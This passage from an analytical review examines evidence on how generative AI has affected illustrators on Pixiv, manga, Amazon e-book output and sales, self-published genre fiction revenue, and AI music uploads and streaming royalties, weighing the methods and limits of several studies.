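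Most people on Pixiv had little income to lose. Only 2.3 per cent of the illustrators, about 15,700 people, were commercial by Kim and colleagues' definition. The 10.1 per cent fall therefore mainly describes hobbyists, and the study has no data on what the commercial illustrators earned from subscriptions, requests or sales elsewhere.

The direct evidence on artists' earnings is conflicting. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found more early signs of artists changing how they work, mostly by using AI for ideas and support, than of immediate harm to their jobs. IntelliNews' *Japanese artist earnings drop as generative AI rises* (2026) reports that a significant portion of Japan's independent artists say they have already suffered financially. These accounts are more relevant to illustrators on Pixiv, but artists who lose work can't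 always tell whether AI was the reason.

### Comics since 2022

AI image generators did not affect comic artists at first, because the generators of 2022 could not keep a character consistent from one picture to the next. Researchers have since worked on that problem. *StoryDiffusion* is a method for keeping a series of pictures consistent, and *MangaFlow* (2026) presents a system that turns a story into finished manga.

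Unseen Japan's *How an AI Manga Became a Bestseller on Japan’s Largest e-Book Store* reports that a comic made with AI reached the top of Comic C'moA's young adult chart at the start of 2026. Automaton's *AI-generated manga becomes top-ranked in Japan’s biggest e-book store* quotes the manga editor Kazuaki Ishibashi, who suspected that only creators still care whether a comic is AI-made. But the comic was rated only 3.1 stars, according to Kotaku, while the titles below it on the chart had between 3.8 and 4.3.

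Amateur comic artists have faced the same competition. Shueisha, the publisher of *Weekly Shonen Jump*, runs a monthly readers' vote for beginners and publishes the winner on its digital service. According to Automaton's *Shonen Jump publisher disqualifies AI-generated manga after it ranked no. 1*, an AI-made entry came first, and Shueisha disqualified it. Otherwise, Shueisha would have published the AI comic instead of a human beginner's.

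One bestseller and one contest suggest that comics are no longer the reliable comparison group they were in 2022, though they don't show that comic artists in general have lost readers. If AI comics now take bookmarks from comic artists too, repeating the Pixiv study on current data would understate the illustrators' loss.

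## AI-assisted e-books on Amazon: how many appear and how much they are read

Illustrators on Pixiv uploaded less after AI arrived, but Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors on Amazon have released more books. The two economists also measured how much people read the new books, so their study is relevant to both quality and crowding out.

Reimers and Waldfogel have revised their study several times in 2026, and their conclusions have become more cautious. The newest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), has "Usage" in its title where earlier versions had "Quality". In it, they conclude that AI books benefited readers only modestly. The yearly estimates behind that conclusion are in the May 2026 version.

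### Three times as many books

Amazon's search tool shows roughly how many e-books appeared in a given category and month. The monthly number of new English-language titles was about 100,000 from 2020 to mid-2022 and over 300,000 by late 2025.

| Year | New e-books | Share with detected AI text | New e-books without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | near zero | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
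| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

The shares in the table are yearly averages. The share also rose within each year, reaching 30 per cent during 2023, 45 per cent during 2024 and over 60 per cent during 2025. Multiplying the two middle columns gives about 1.6 million AI books in 2025, or nine tenths of the growth since 2022. The number of books without detected AI text has no clear trend.

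Growth varied widely by genre. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new titles as the busiest month of 2022. The multiple was 6.9 for sports, 5.3 for self-help and about 3 for romance and mystery, but only 1.3 for literature and fiction. There is little sign of a surge outside Amazon. The number of new ISBNs, the standard numbers that publishers buy for their books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024.

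A few people publish very large numbers of books. The January version of Reimers and Waldfogel's study covers eight small subject areas, where the tenth most prolific author released about 20 books a year before 2023 and more than 100 in 2025. One author's 456 titles had received 37 ratings in total. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reports that Amazon limits self-published authors to three uploads a day, but that still allows over 1,000 books a year.

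Amazon's search lists only books still on sale, so the counts leave out any that Amazon or their authors have withdrawn. If many AI books from 2023 and 2024 have been withdrawn, the number of new AI books rose faster at first than the table shows.

### Sampling, previews and ratings

Amazon shows only the first and last 75 pages of any search, with 16 books on each page. Reimers and Waldfogel drew ten random pages for each of 30 categories in each month from 2020 to 2025. In the seven largest categories they drew the pages from subcategories, because searching the whole category would have shown only books from the start and end of each month. They weighted each book by the number of books it represents, so that small categories would not have as much influence as large ones. If a category had 8,000 releases in a month, each of its 160 sampled books counts as 50.

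To find AI text, they ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of these books through Pangram. They counted a book as AI if Pangram flagged any part of its preview, though only about 5 per cent of the books mixed human and AI text. Pangram found almost no AI text in books from 2020 to 2022, so false alarms must be rare. Missed AI text is a bigger worry. A book with a human opening and a generated middle counts as human, and Pangram missed nearly all the excerpts from fine-tuned models in the MFA experiment. The detected share covers only writing. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, images and translations, but does not pass these disclosures on to customers.

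Amazon does not publish sales either, so Reimers and Waldfogel used each book's number of ratings as a proxy for sales. They checked the ratings against sales estimates from the data service Bookstat for e-books sold between 2017 and 2022. The correlation between ratings and sales was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months, where 1 is a perfect match. Ratings are therefore a poor guide to one book's sales but a reasonable guide to average sales across thousands of books.

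To correct for the books' ages, Reimers and Waldfogel counted ratings in February and April 2026, measured how quickly books of each age gained them, and projected every book's count forward to the age of six years. The growth rates for the later years can only come from books published before ChatGPT. If an AI-written guide to this year's software goes out of date faster than those books did, the projection would overstate its ratings.

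### Average books and the 500th-best book

In Reimers and Waldfogel's model, each new book's appeal is a random draw from a bell curve. AI increases the number of books but lowers their average appeal. The effect on readers depends on which book one looks at. Suppose a category's monthly releases rise from 3,000 to 9,000 while average appeal falls by half a standard deviation, the usual unit for the spread of a bell curve.

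| Book | Appeal among 3,000 | Appeal among 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average book | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Book at the edge of the top tenth | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| 1,000th best | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 500th best | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| 200th best | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 100th best | 1.83 | 1.79 |

The book ranked 500th is better than before because it now has to beat many more rivals. It is in the top 6 per cent of 9,000 books, whereas the previous one was in the top 17 per cent of 3,000. This advantage disappears higher up the list, because very few books drawn from a distribution with a lower average are extremely appealing. Readers who get as far as the 500th book are better off, but the author who used to hold that place is not, because that book, with an appeal of 0.97, is now only about the 640th best.

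After 2022 the average book on Amazon received fewer projected ratings, and so did books at any given percentile, while books at most fixed ranks received more. These changes were larger in the categories where releases grew fastest. In the regression, when a category's releases double, its average book gets about 35 per cent fewer ratings, books ranked below about 600th in their category and month get more than twice as many, and the top 200 show no detectable change. This comparison could mislead if AI writers were drawn to subjects where demand was changing for other reasons.

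The gains are among books that sell little. The January version estimated that the median book ranked 1,000th in its category and month sells 57 copies in five years, compared with 686 for the median book ranked 100th. Some of these sales are loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which includes about half of all the titles. The January averages imply that the top 200 books in each category and month receive more than half of all ratings, so AI has barely changed the quality of the most-read books.

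A bell curve may not fit AI books. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, a Justified Posteriors podcast episode about the January version, economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin suggested that AI makes it easier to write a good-enough book but produces fewer hits, because it makes books more alike. Research on the sameness of AI stories supports their view. Hits also depend on word of mouth and an author's existing readers, which an extra thousand titles do not provide.

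### Fewer ratings for AI-assisted books

Among books from 2023 to 2025, those with detected AI text had 61 per cent fewer projected ratings than other books in the same category and month. The gap in sales is probably smaller. In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that sales are proportional to ratings raised to the power 0.667, which implies about 47 per cent fewer sales. They estimated that exponent from e-books that sold reasonably well before mid-2022, so it may not apply to books that hardly sell.

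Readers also like AI books less by two other measures. The average star rating of AI books was 0.2 lower on Amazon's five-star scale, after the same controls. Their sales ranks were also worse, by about 35 per cent among books with recent sales and by a factor of two when books without recent sales are included. AI books did worse despite their lower average price, about $8 against $16.50 for the rest of the sample.

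Authors who use AI differ from those who don't, so the gap does not show that AI writes worse books than people do. In the eight subject areas, more than 40 per cent of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 per cent of those by returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful used AI more. New authors have no following, so even a good first book may get few ratings.

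Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI and non-AI books by the same author to separate the effect of using AI from differences between authors. The table shows their estimates converted to percentages.

| Year | AI books against all others | AI books against the same author's other books | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% fewer ratings | 35% fewer | 40% |
| 2024 | 84% fewer | 30% fewer | 35% |
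| 2025 | 78% fewer | 29% fewer | 37% |

Between 60 and 65 per cent of the gap exists because weaker or less established authors choose AI. The rest remains when AI-assisted books are compared with other books by the same author. Even that remainder may overstate the damage done by AI, since authors might use it for the books they care about least. The comparison also leaves out authors with more than ten books, including those who publish hundreds.

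Benzell argued on the podcast that established authors can ignore AI, so they should use it only where it improves a book. The comparison suggests that they accept less popular books in order to write faster. On the 2025 figures, an author who can write at least 1.4 times as many books with AI collects more ratings in total, even though each book gets 29 per cent fewer. If many authors do this, they all compete with more titles.

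The gap narrowed every year, and Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the narrowing within each author's own work to better technology. The evidence for this is thin, because the same-author gap fell only from 35 to 29 per cent, well within the margin of error, and hardly changed once they controlled for how many AI books the author had already published. Measured in logarithms, the same-author decline accounts for about a seventh of the total narrowing. Most of the rest came from more capable authors taking up AI.

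### What readers gain

Economists measure the benefit to buyers as consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how much larger the benefit from each year's new e-books was than it would have been if only the books without AI had existed. They used a standard model of choice, in which the benefit is proportional to

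ln(1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1 − σ)))^(1 − σ))

Here δ is the appeal of one book, calculated from its ratings, and Σ sums over all the books on offer. σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily one book replaces another. When σ is near 1, a new book takes almost all its readers from other books, and when σ is near 0, it mostly adds reading that would not otherwise have happened. Reimers and Waldfogel set σ at 0.443, an estimate from their earlier research on book reviews.

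On these assumptions, AI books raised the benefit by 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel do not work out what the formula implies for human authors. Removing the AI books reduces the sum by exactly their share of all ratings, so one can calculate that share from the gain, and then the readers that human-written books lost. The last two columns of the table give the approximate results.

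| Year | AI share of new titles | Gain to readers | AI share of ratings | Ratings lost by other books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 34% | 3.3% | 6% | 2.5% |
| 2025 | 53% | 7.2% | 12% | 5.4% |

Of every 100 ratings for new e-books in 2025, about 12 went to AI books. In the model, seven of those come from extra reading and five would have gone to human-written books. The split depends heavily on σ. At 0.75, the gain to readers in 2025 falls to 3.2 per cent and the loss to other books rises to about 9 per cent, while at 0.25 the figures are 9.8 and 3 per cent. Since the value of σ predates AI books, the 5.4 per cent rests on an assumption about substitution, not a measurement of it. The model also spreads the loss evenly over all human-written books, but travel writers have surely lost more readers than novelists.

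The estimated benefit could not have been negative, because in this formula a bad book adds nothing but wastes no one's time. The formula therefore leaves out the congestion that drives buyers away in Goldberg and Lam's model. An economist writing on the blog Conversable Economist accepts that there is a modest gain if people can easily ignore the bad books, and adds that much book-buying, in romance and mystery for example, is in the middle range of quality where AI has added titles. The percentages also refer only to the year's new releases, so the gain is smaller as a share of all reading, which includes older books.

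Earlier versions gave far larger estimates. In January, Reimers and Waldfogel put the long-run benefit at a quarter to a half. They compared books from 2020 to 2022 with books from 2023 to 2025, then calculated the benefit for different numbers of releases. With no growth in releases, lower average quality would have cut the benefit by 13 per cent, but a tripling would have raised it by 53 per cent. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the study's publisher, gives only 10 per cent for a tripling. The May version's estimate is the most credible of the three because it uses AI detection to compare books from the same year.

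### More books from established authors

Reimers and Waldfogel tested for crowding out with a complete list of the 479,650 books published between 2008 and 2025 in the eight subject areas, which include romantasy (romantic fantasy), world history and sports biography. They followed authors who first published between 2010 and 2022, grouped them by the month of their first book, and allowed for how output normally changes over a career. The number of books these authors released was steady from 2020 to mid-2023 and rose above that level from 2024.

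The newest version adds that their output of books without AI stayed stable, so the additional titles contain AI. In the studies of pictures, by contrast, people uploaded less non-AI work. One reason may be that a book takes much longer to make, so authors who want to publish more have a strong motive to use AI for the extra titles. Many more authors may use AI than detection shows. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45 per cent used it to assist their work, which can include tasks such as research and marketing that leave no trace in a preview.

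The finding is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The test counts books, so one author who publishes ten more titles with AI can hide the loss of nine who each published one book a year and gave up. Unlike the studies of stock images and Pixiv, it has no comparison group that AI did not affect. The eight areas were chosen because they were small enough to collect in full, and may not resemble the rest of Amazon. The May version concluded that AI "has not displaced" established authors, but the newest summary omits that phrase.

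Even a solid rise in releases would not show that authors earn as much as before. Suppose a novelist used to publish two books a year that sold 500 copies each, and now publishes three that sell 300 each. Output has risen by half, but sales have fallen from 1,000 copies to 900. An author may publish more because each book earns less. The study has no data on royalties. Rogelberg reports that in genre fiction, where researchers have estimated revenue, the number of selling books has grown about twice as fast as the money readers spend on them.

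## Genre fiction: whether AI books reduce human authors' sales

Tuhin Chakrabarty, who also ran the MFA experiment, led a study of whether human authors now earn less. His team used daily sales records for self-published genre fiction, which means romance, fantasy, mystery and other books that follow familiar patterns. They conclude that AI books have taken revenue from human-written ones because there are so many of them. Their data make it likely that revenue per book fell, but are much weaker evidence that AI caused the fall.

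### Sales records and full texts

The sales records came from one of the "Big Five", the largest English-language publishers. They cover about 500,000 e-books, which account for at least 95 per cent of the copies that sell each day. Chakrabarty and colleagues started with all the self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026. They dropped every book whose Amazon sales rank had never been better than 1.5 million, because these had practically no sales, and drew a random sample of 15,000 from the rest. Removing books with unusable sales data left 14,419, about 60 per cent of them romance. They followed sales until the end of June 2026, so that even the newest books had 90 days on sale.

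They also collected the full text of every book, by asking authors, borrowing from libraries or buying copies, and ran each chapter through the Pangram detector. Pangram splits a text into passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of passages not labelled "Human Written", which may include passages that an author wrote and then polished with AI. The researchers call a score above 25 per cent "substantial AI text" and any lower score above zero "light AI text".

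Scanning whole books catches AI text that a preview misses, but it also gives the detector more chances to be wrong. Pangram wrongly flags 0.04 per cent of human texts, according to its developer's tests. If that rate applied separately to each of 200 passages in a novel, about 8 per cent of novels written entirely by people would have at least one flagged passage and drop out of the "no AI text" group. Such errors would hardly ever push the flagged share of a book over 25 per cent. Missed AI text is harder to rule out, since *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. Any AI books that Pangram missed would count as human-written and, if they sold badly, lower the average sales of that group.

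### Revenue by amount of AI text

Books with substantial AI text made up a fifth of books but accounted for only 12.1 per cent of copies sold and 11.3 per cent of revenue during their launch period (pre-orders and the first 90 days after release). Chakrabarty and colleagues also give totals for other cut-offs, and the differences between them show which books did badly.

| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of launch revenue | Revenue per title (average book = 100) |
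|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 72.5% | 115 |
| Up to 10% | 12.2% | 12.3% | 101 |
| 10 to 25% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 80 |
| 25 to 50% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 85 |
| Over 50% | 15.0% | 7.1% | 47 |

Books that were mostly AI text earned less than half the average, those that were between a quarter and a half AI text earned 85 per cent of it, and those with only traces of AI text earned as much as the average book. A novelist who drafts some chapters with AI therefore competes more closely with human authors than someone who generates whole books. The table does not show that heavy AI use makes a book sell worse, because less established authors may rely on AI more, as Reimers and Waldfogel found.

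Among self-published books released since January 2023, those with substantial AI text accounted for almost no sales in early 2023 and about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026, when books with light AI text accounted for another 19 per cent. AI's share of all genre-fiction sales must be smaller, because the sample leaves out older novels and those from traditional publishers, which contain much less AI text. The Week's *When bots write books* (2026) reports that human authors still dominate the book charts.

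Chakrabarty and colleagues also ranked the books in each genre every week and kept the top 25. The share of new entrants to these lists with substantial AI text rose from almost zero to 31 per cent. The lists include only books in the sample, so they are not Amazon's own charts, and a place on them was easier to get when the sample was small. The researchers' growth figures imply that it held only about 380 books at the end of March 2023, or 47 per genre on average. By 2026 there were about 1,800 per genre.

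Human-written books also dropped off these lists faster for a time. The share that stayed on from one quarter to the next fell to about 28 per cent and later recovered to 62 per cent. Without figures from before 2023, the normal rate of turnover is unknown.

### Growth since 2023

The study's best-known figures compare the first quarter of 2023 with the first quarter of 2026. By the later quarter, the total number of books released since January 2023 was 38.3 times as large, and 19.2 times as many titles were selling. Readers, however, were spending only 8.9 times as much and buying 7.3 times as many copies. Chakrabarty and colleagues interpret this as a market in which the number of books is growing faster than revenue. *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*, Holloway's news summary for a self-publishers' association, misreported the multiples as rises of nearly 20 and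 10 per cent.

Even when read correctly, these figures prove little, because the data include no books from before January 2023. If authors had released the same number of books in each of the 13 quarters, the total would still have grown 13-fold. The 38-fold increase therefore means that quarterly releases averaged about three times their first-quarter level, similar to the tripling that Reimers and Waldfogel found in romance.

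The number of selling books could also grow faster than revenue without any AI. Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and 25 per cent less in every quarter after that. By the thirteenth quarter 1,300 books are selling, but together they earn only 3.9 times what the first 100 earned in their first quarter. Revenue per selling book has fallen by 70 per cent, from $1,000 to about $300, only because older books have accumulated. In the real data, it fell by about 54 per cent.

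### Equal launch periods

A fairer comparison takes each book's revenue over the same launch period and groups books by year of release. Revenue per book that sold at least one copy was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books without AI text. Using the same launch period keeps the buildup of older books from distorting the averages, and excluding books with AI text keeps large numbers of poor AI books from lowering them. This is the study's best evidence that human authors earn less per book.

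Revenue per book did not fall steadily. It rose for the 2024 releases in all three groups, then dropped below its 2023 level in 2025. AI books were already multiplying in 2024, so something else must have raised revenue that year, such as a change in what readers wanted or in how Amazon promoted new books. A similar change could have lowered it in 2025. Three years of releases are too few to separate a trend from ordinary ups and downs, and the data don't show whether revenue per book was already falling before 2023.

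The average for books without AI text could also fall because authors change groups. Suppose 100 authors each publish one book, and ten of the books earn $5,000 while the other 90 earn $500, for an average of $950. Four of the ten successful authors then start using AI for a few passages, which moves their books to the "light AI text" group. The average for the remaining books is $781, a fall of 18 per cent, although no author's sales have fallen. This is plausible because Reimers and Waldfogel found that more capable authors have been taking up AI.

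The average for all books avoids this problem because authors who start using AI stay in it, but weak AI books pull it down. Either average can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to lost sales. Both fell, which makes a real loss more likely, but both distortions could have happened at once. Following the same authors from year to year would avoid them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the genre covering fantasy, the supernatural and horror shows that AI is responsible for human authors' lower sales. AI reached that genre last and spread least there, and revenue per book without AI text rose by 35 per cent. This counts against a market-wide decline as the explanation. But one genre out of eight can do well simply because it is in fashion, which would also explain why its human authors prospered.

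Science fiction fits the pattern less well. It was one of the three genres where AI books' share of the top 25 rose most, yet its revenue per book rose by 4 per cent overall. Revenue per book fell among books without AI text, so books with some AI text must have done well.

### Crowded genres and Kindle Unlimited

The researchers also compared months and genres by how much of the catalogue was AI-heavy. Books without AI text held about 88 per cent of the top 25 places where AI-heavy books were least common, and about 63 per cent where they were most common. Much of this difference follows from AI-heavy books making up more of the titles. If they were 30 per cent of a genre's titles and sold as well as the rest, they would fill about 30 per cent of the top places even if every human author sold as many copies as before.

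A book that loses its place in Amazon's rankings can still lose sales as a result, because shoppers find books through rankings and recommendations. Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that Amazon might not even suggest a little-known author's book among related books. The researchers could not test this because they could not see Amazon's recommendations, search results or advertising.

Kindle Unlimited seems to help AI books. Its subscribers borrow books at no extra cost, and Amazon pays authors for the pages subscribers read. Books without AI text had a larger share of sales than AI-heavy books everywhere, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres with the most books in the programme than in those with the fewest. This is likely because subscribers can try an unknown author without paying extra. However, the researchers had only eight genres and left out the middle ones, so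 each side of the comparison contains very few. They also could not separate borrowed copies from purchased ones, and they calculated revenue by multiplying copies by price, so their figures probably count borrowed books as purchases.

Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are "associational" and that they do not read the Kindle Unlimited result as causal. But elsewhere in the paper they write that the study documents a "depressive effect" of AI titles on sales of human-authored books, a causal claim that the data do not support. They also say that the direction of their results would hold beyond Amazon, although all their data come from Amazon.

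### High-volume authors and big sellers

The best-known high-volume author is Coral Hart, a romance novelist in South Africa. Hart told PublishDrive she had written 90 books before using Anthropic's Claude. Newser's *With AI, Romance Novelist's Books Are Done in 45 Minutes* (2026) reports that she used to write up to a dozen books a year. In 2025 she published more than 200 under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies in total. According to Futurism, none was a huge hit. A Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) gives newer figures of 370 AI-assisted novels since 2025 and earnings in the "high six figures".

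Hart says that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release at least one book a month. She averaged nine or ten books per pen name in 2025, close to that rate. Each book sold about 250 copies on average, so her income depends on publishing many of them. These are her own figures, and Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* points out that she sells courses on writing romance with AI, which gives her a reason to make it look profitable.

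Publishing many books does not guarantee sales. Bill Johns has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on Amazon, and some have never sold a copy, according to Krass in *AI-Assisted Writing*. Johns tries to publish ten a week, which Krass gives as Amazon's maximum, but Rogelberg reports a limit of three a day, about twice as many.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tracked 824 author names for up to a year after each one's first book with substantial AI text. Only 311 released more books a month than before. Most of the increase came from the 385 who released further AI-heavy books, 287 of whom raised their output. That group was bound to look productive, because the researchers selected its members for having published more. Some were new names with no earlier books, so anything they released counted as an increase. The most productive quarter of the 385 released 60.5 per cent of the group's further AI-heavy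 books. The true share is probably higher, because the study counted names, and an author like Hart would appear as 21 people.

The biggest earners needed few titles. The most successful author name brought in $1.7 million in a year from eight AI-heavy books. The best-selling book brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies, more copies than Hart sold of all her 2025 novels combined. Each of the top 15 books brought in at least $220,000. These sums are what customers paid before Amazon took its share, so the authors received less.

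Such hits don't fit the researchers' conclusion that AI reshaped the market without competing on quality. A book that sells 80,000 copies has appealed to many readers, perhaps because a skilled author did most of the work or because it had a publisher-sized advertising budget. If hits like this earn much of the revenue from AI books, limiting how many titles an author may upload would do little to protect other authors' sales.

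### Rare phrases from existing books

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether successful AI books borrow the wording of older ones. They looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large copy of the web. One example from an AI-heavy book is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". They then calculated the percentage of each book's words that belong to such phrases.

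| Books | Share of words in rare phrases |
|---|---|
| 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text | 41.6% |
| 200 top-earning self-published books without AI text | 37.2% |
| 200 winners and nominees of major literary prizes | 19.1% |

Krass concludes from this that "the degree of copying is high". But human-written bestsellers contain almost as many rare phrases as AI-heavy ones, and the much larger difference is between genre fiction and prize-winning fiction. Genre authors repeatedly describe similar scenes, so they often use similar wording. The researchers say that the measure cannot show that anyone copied a particular book. Since AI stories resemble one another, some matches might also be with other AI-written books, if Google Books includes them.

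Among AI-heavy books, one that earned ten times as much as another had, on average, 7.6 percentage points more of its words in rare phrases. The researchers found no clear link for human-written books, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.063). If the link is real, it suggests that the best-selling AI books are the most like what readers already buy and the most likely to replace human-written ones.

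### Falling revenue and steady ratings

Reimers and Waldfogel concluded in May 2026 that AI had not displaced established authors, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues found that human-written books lost revenue and rank. Differences in their methods explain part of the conflict.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | A sample of all e-books on Amazon, and every title in eight small subject areas | Self-published genre fiction with some sales |
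| Release dates | 2020 to 2025, and 2008 to 2025 in the subject areas | January 2023 to March 2026 |
| What counts as an AI book | Any AI text in a 1,000-word preview | More than 25% AI text in the whole book |
| Outcomes | Ratings and number of releases | Revenue, copies sold and sales rank |
| Result for human authors | Established authors released more, and ratings per book held steady | Revenue per book without AI text fell in seven of eight genres |

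The books in these studies barely overlap. Half of Reimers and Waldfogel's eight subject areas are non-fiction (economics, world history, US travel and sports biography). The fiction areas include fantasy, where Chakrabarty and colleagues also found human authors doing well. Romance had one of the lowest AI shares of Amazon's 30 categories in Reimers and Waldfogel's data, although press accounts often describe it as the centre of AI writing. The average across all 30 could therefore be steady while romance authors lose income, or the other way round.

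The two tests for AI text also classify books differently, because one uses only a 1,000-word preview, about 1 per cent of a long novel. Reimers and Waldfogel report that established authors' non-AI output is stable, but some of those books may have a human-written opening and an AI-generated middle, and Chakrabarty and colleagues would count them as AI.

Releases and revenue can also move in opposite directions. Jess Michaels, a historical romance author, has published 117 novels since 1999, ten of them USA Today bestsellers. The Week reports that her sales have dropped so sharply that she is thinking of giving up. While she keeps publishing, she counts as an active author whom AI has not crowded out. Her case shows how the two results can both be true, though she cannot know how much of her loss is due to AI. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace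 their work* describes a survey of 332 people in literary work, who also cannot know how much of any loss is due to AI. The survey records what novelists expect, not what they have sold.

Reimers and Waldfogel's model gives a rough estimate of the sales that other books lose to AI books. If AI books take a share *s* of sales, other books lose about 1 − (1 − *s*)^σ of theirs, where σ is again how easily one book replaces another. If AI-heavy books make up 20 per cent of sales and σ is 0.443, other books lose about 9 per cent. Romance novels probably replace one another more easily than books in general do, and at a σ of 0.75 the loss is about 15 per cent. Neither study observed what buyers of AI books would have bought instead.

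The two studies still disagree about how well human-written books sell. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, the average book without AI text had about as many projected ratings in 2025 as before ChatGPT, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues found that such books earned less. Price cuts are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because average revenue per copy in the genre-fiction data rose by about a fifth between early 2023 and early 2026. Differences between genres could explain it. The projected ratings could also be too high for human-written novels, if the large number of new titles now pushes them out of view within months.

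## Music streaming: many AI uploads, few streams

AI songs have so far drawn very little listening, even though music streaming works much like Kindle Unlimited, which seems to help AI books. They entered an already saturated market. *The AI Music Streaming Flood* (Ingham, 2026) reports data from the research company Luminate showing that streaming services held 253 million tracks at the end of 2025. About 55 million of them had no plays that year, and 88 per cent had fewer than 1,000. AI explains only part of this, since the French service Deezer detected just 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025.

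### AI tracks on Deezer

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures because it has run its own detection software since January 2025. The software detects traces, usually inaudible, that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in a recording. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. However, in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (2026), Wu, Passananti and colleagues found current detection methods inaccurate or easy to defeat. Deezer also sells its software to other companies, so it benefits when AI music looks like a serious problem.

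AI tracks made up roughly 10 per cent of daily uploads to Deezer in January 2025 and 44 per cent by April 2026 (The Next Web, *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI*, 2026). In July Deezer announced that their share had passed half. The company now receives about 90,000 AI tracks a day, and they made up more than 50 per cent of uploads on peak days in June.

People have not uploaded less music in response. Deezer's figures for April 2026 put AI tracks at 75,000, or 44 per cent of uploads. From these, Ingham calculated a total of about 170,000 uploads, which leaves about 95,000 other tracks, compared with 90,000 in January 2025. On the stock-image site and Pixiv, by contrast, human uploads fell. The Deezer evidence is weaker because it has no comparison group and the 95,000 include songs that people made partly with AI, which the software does not count as AI tracks.

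Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters upload tracks and use bots to play them repeatedly to collect royalties. If 85 per cent of AI streams are fake, AI tracks make up 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of genuine listening. Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks the service received were entirely AI-made but that they drew less than 0.5 per cent of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*.

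Deezer's figures don't establish its conclusion that fraud is the main reason people upload AI tracks, because they describe streams, and most AI tracks may have hardly any streams, real or fake. Many uploaders are probably just hoping for a hit, a strategy Wu and colleagues call "spray and pray", in which AI musicians release large numbers of tracks in many genres. By Deezer's numbers, AI tracks account for only between a tenth and a third of all fake plays, and the rest go to music that the software does not class as AI.

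### How the royalty pool spreads losses

A streaming service puts part of its income into a pool and divides it in proportion to plays, so an artist with 1 per cent of the streams gets 1 per cent of the pool. Each additional play therefore lowers the payment for every other play.

Suppose a service has $400,000 to share out for a month in which people play human-made music 97 million times. AI tracks add another 3 million plays, of which 85 per cent are fake, the upper end of Deezer's range. For simplicity, all plays of human-made music are genuine.

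| | Human artists' total | Artist with 1 million plays |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tracks | $400,000 | $4,124 |
| AI tracks, with every play paid | $388,000 | $4,000 |
| AI tracks, with fake plays removed | $398,153 | $4,105 |

Human artists lose 3 per cent of their income if the service pays for every play, and about 0.5 per cent if it catches all the fraud. They lose this money even though listeners play human-made music just as often as before. Each sale of an AI novel brings in more money, but a subscriber's play of an AI song does not, so the payment for it comes from other artists. AI songs add revenue only if they attract new subscribers or more advertising.

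Low-value plays have the same effect even when they are real. Spotify's spam filter targets people who upload tracks lasting just over 30 seconds, long enough to earn a royalty, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. An hour of 31-second tracks produces 116 plays, compared with 17 for an hour of three-and-a-half-minute songs, so the person who uploaded the short tracks collects nearly seven times as much.

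The harm to artists depends heavily on what each service does. Deezer removes fraudulent streams from the royalty pool and says the effect on human artists' royalties is minimal. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) notes that Tidal pays nothing for AI songs and that Bandcamp, which sells music directly, bans them. Such policies do less against songs that imitate a particular singer and divert that singer's fans. Sony Music said in March 2026 that it had asked services to remove more than 135,000 AI impersonations of its artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*.

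### Why so few people hear AI songs

Deezer attributes the low number of streams to its policy of keeping every AI track it detects out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so these figures may not reflect listeners' judgment of the music. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports more than 42 million excluded tracks by August 2026. Subscribers can still search for an AI song or follow a link to one, but they will rarely come across one by chance.

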